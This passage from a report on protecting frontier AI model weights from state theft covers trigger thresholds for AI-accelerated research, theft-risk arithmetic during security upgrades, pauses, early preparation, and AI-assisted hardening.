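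A third possibility is that acceleration has begun but will run into limits. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he had thought. But he changed his mind only moderately about what would follow, because researchers might run short of computing power for experiments. He thinks the doubling so far rules out the strongest versions of that argument, but not versions in which the shortage comes later.

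The slower forecasts would give a company much more time. Adding another 20 months to Todd's dates would leave two to three years, enough for most of the slow projects if the company started now. But these forecasts don't justify waiting for a later trigger, partly because a model can become worth stealing well before it can do a researcher's whole job, for example if it can find weaknesses in encryption.

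### When a company notices its own trigger

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, a model meets it when overall progress has reached, or will soon reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. An earlier version of the policy tied a similar threshold to protection against states, although the definitions may have differed.

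It took most of 2026 to work out where Anthropic stood:

| Date in 2026 | Judgment |
|---|---|
| May | METR (2026) finds that Anthropic's February risk report doesn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research |
| August | Anthropic's public report puts the speed-up at less than a factor of two |
| Early November | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
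| 6 November | Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed it |

METR's objections in May included the small sample in Anthropic's staff survey and the possibility that research could speed up greatly before AI fully automated it. The August report is more troubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate of the speed-up just below two and said that one above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from figures in that version. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) shows that the public instead heard that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster but not twice as fast.

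Anthropic also expected its central estimate to be too high, so it had some reason to say the threshold had not yet been reached. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. A plan to do nothing at 1.97 and start a two-year upgrade at 2 requires more precision than the tests have.

In his February 2025 talk, Painter described research tasks that METR had designed to take an expert eight hours. AI models were already doing about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. He concluded that companies would find it increasingly hard to show that a model could not do something dangerous, and suggested basing triggers on how much a company uses AI internally. Anthropic's figure for Claude's share of research is such a measure, and in 2026 it gave a clearer signal than the argument over a factor of two.

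### The chance of a theft during the upgrade

A company whose hardening time is no longer than its warning time can still lose the weights before it finishes hardening, because a thief may strike earlier than the company planned for.

Suppose thieves succeed at a constant rate of *h* per month. The chance of getting through a short period Δ without a theft is about 1 − hΔ. Multiplying the chances for every such period in an upgrade of *T* months gives exp(−hT), so

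chance of loss = 1 − exp(−hT).

At h = 0.05 per month, the chance of theft during an upgrade is 7% if the upgrade takes six weeks, 26% if it takes six months and 70% if it takes two years. At 0.01 the three figures are 1%, 6% and 21%, and at 0.10 they are 13%, 45% and 91%. These rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured the true rate, and it must differ between companies. When Dean polled security professionals, they strongly agreed that a state would steal a leading US model before 2030. A 90% chance of that over five years would imply a monthly rate of about 0.04.

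A late start or an earlier theft makes the result worse:

| Upgrade time | Trigger noticed at once | Trigger noticed three months late | 20% chance of a copy already stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 7% | 20% | 25% |
| Six months | 26% | 36% | 41% |
| Two years | 70% | 74% | 76% |

The delay nearly triples the risk for the six-week upgrade but hardly changes it for the two-year one. A company that can harden quickly therefore gains most from better detection, while a company facing two years of construction gains most from starting earlier. In the last column, no upgrade, however fast, can bring the risk below 20%. Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on Anthropic's security, said in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that he expected that states had already stolen weights.

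Assuming a constant rate is also too simple, since quick containment lowers the rate. If a company cut it from 0.05 to 0.02 after a month by deleting spare copies and limiting outgoing data, the chance of loss over two years would fall from 70% to 40%. But attackers try harder as models become more valuable. Dean expected the share of employees leaking secrets from leading US companies to double during 2026. If the overall rate started at 0.05 and doubled every year, the chance of loss over two years would rise from 70% to 93%.

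Some risk remains after the upgrade ends. Dean's standard for secure weights is a 95% chance of withstanding a two-month attempt. A company that meets it would still have a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of losing its best model within a year if a capable attacker made six such attempts in a row.

### Pausing until the upgrade is done

If a company stops developing its models when it reaches the trigger, it avoids making the problem worse, and its engineers can rebuild systems while nobody is using them. OpenAI's pause on Astra lasted at most 89 days, and Anthropic has delayed a release by six weeks, but neither is long enough for that rebuilding. A pause that covered the 23 months of the office conversion would be eight times as long as OpenAI's.

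The stored weights still need guarding in the meantime. At the illustrative rate, a paused model has a 14% chance of being stolen over 89 days if it stays on the same network. A company that isn't using the model can lower that risk by moving the weights to encrypted drives in a vault and deleting every other copy, which could take days. But then nobody can test the model, study its behavior or use it to help with the upgrade.

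Rivals also limit how long developers can pause. Dean put the US lead over China at around six months, which would be long enough for a short pause but not a two-year one. In 2025 Painter thought developers were quite likely to feel pressure to break their own rules because someone else was breaking theirs. If a company does so, he wants it to say openly that it can no longer manage the risk and to ask the government to step in. He also thought it useful for companies to admit that they won't follow their rules if others don't, because governments then know which rules to impose on everyone.

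In June 2026 Anthropic called for something similar, a way to slow or pause advanced AI development worldwide that each side could verify, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder quotes its warning that AI able to design its own successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Such an agreement would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of a long pause, but it would take time to negotiate, and inspectors would need secure ways to check computing sites. It therefore can't replace hardening in a plan that has to work next year.

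### Preparing before the need is proven

Preparation changes the arithmetic more than a pause does. The SL5 Task Force's plan would leave at most six months of work for after the trigger. If it cut a two-year upgrade to six months, the chance of loss at h = 0.05 would fall from 70% to 26%. Let *p* be the chance that the company ever needs the protection, and *V* the harm a theft would do. Preparing is worthwhile if it costs less than

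(0.70 − 0.26) × p × V = 0.44pV.

With an even chance of needing it, the company should be willing to spend up to 22% of the harm. A company that counts only its own losses would spend less.

Ladish guessed that full protection against the top states would take about a third of an AI company's budget. He thought the research alone might take five years, or until early 2029 counting from early 2024. He also thought the problem was solvable because engineers already know how to secure most of the parts.

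Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, made the strongest case for hardening immediately in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected protection against states to take years and several rounds of trial and error, so a company that waited would eventually have to either continue and let China steal its work or pause and risk its lead. He thought the government would eventually demand a crackdown anyway, and that imposing extreme security suddenly would slow research far more than adding it gradually. He argued that American companies would do better to work at 90% of full speed and keep their advantage than to work at full speed and have it all stolen.

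Aschenbrenner's argument is hardest to rebut for research know-how, which a company can lose before any trigger occurs. He therefore wanted it protected years before model weights.

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied that a false emergency also does harm. If leaders believe they have only three years, they may nationalize laboratories or shut out foreign researchers, and both would damage the field. He thought another decade would allow safer choices. That would be a good reason to wait if progress were slow, but his evidence of slow progress is out of date. He noted that the best AI score on an earlier ARC test was 43% in July 2024. Two and a half years later, the newest version of the test was no longer much use for distinguishing between the best models.

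Painter's case for trigger policies avoids this argument. People who think dangerous AI is far away lose nothing by agreeing to act if it appears, and people who think it is close get a commitment. If he is right that such policies also lead companies to hire security staff early, they help companies start preparing rather than give them an excuse to wait. The two positions are partly compatible, since a company can order chips and design buildings now and leave the measures that slow down research until the trigger is met.

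This division suits large companies better than small ones. Anthropic's push in spring 2026 took an estimated 31 person-years, so the 30-person firm that Painter mentioned would need about a year of everyone's time to match it. He hoped that someone would make strong security cheap enough for small companies to adopt. They could, for example, rent space in a secure data center that somebody else has built, though its owner would become a target for anyone who wanted several companies' models at once.

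### Using AI to do the work faster

AI may also shorten security upgrades. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner reported moving Bun, a set of programming tools with about 535,000 lines of code, from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Claude wrote the code while one engineer supervised. Rust prevents many of the memory errors that attackers exploit. A company moving its weights into sealed networks would also have to rewrite a lot of software. Without such help, SolarWinds needed a year or more to rebuild one production system.

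Checking code has also become faster. In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. Engineers had earlier spent 20 person-years on a proof for a single operating system kernel, seL4. But a proof covers only specific properties. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size, but it doesn't protect against an attacker with a stolen password.

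How much time this saves depends on the critical path. In the example from the start of the report, the network took four months, vetting six, hardware eight and the building 16, followed by a two-month test. If AI made the network work ten times as fast, the total would be

max(0.4, 6, 8, 16) + 2 = 18 months,

exactly as before. If the company had already finished the other three tracks before the trigger, the same speed-up would cut the remaining time from six months to 2.4. AI assistance is therefore worth most to a company that has prepared the physical parts in advance.

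Anthropic has met a similar limit in its own research, where human review became the slowest step once Claude wrote most of the code, according to The Next Web. In a discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa, one commenter pointed out that if half of a job isn't coding and can't be sped up, even instant coding can only double the output. Review matters even more in security work, because a company that lets a model rewrite its access controls has to be sure the model left no way around them.

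AI would hardly shorten some steps. It can help an architect draw a shielded building, but concrete still has to set and an official has to inspect the walls. It can sort vetting records quickly, but someone has to interview the applicant's former neighbors. It can help chip designers add a security feature sooner, but the factory still needs months to make the chips. Employees also have to accept closer monitoring, and executives have to agree to slow their own research. Agencies moved quickly in the 2015 sprint partly because their staff already had the cards.

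Attackers have the same tools. A model that can find and fix bugs in 123 libraries can also find unfixed bugs in other software, and the AI companies discovered the weaknesses behind December's encryption warnings. Defenders have some advantages, since they can search their own private code first and pay for more computing power than most criminals. But they still have to install each fix on every machine. If AI raises the monthly theft rate from 0.05 to 0.10 while halving the upgrade from 12 months to six, the chance of loss during the upgrade stays at 45%.
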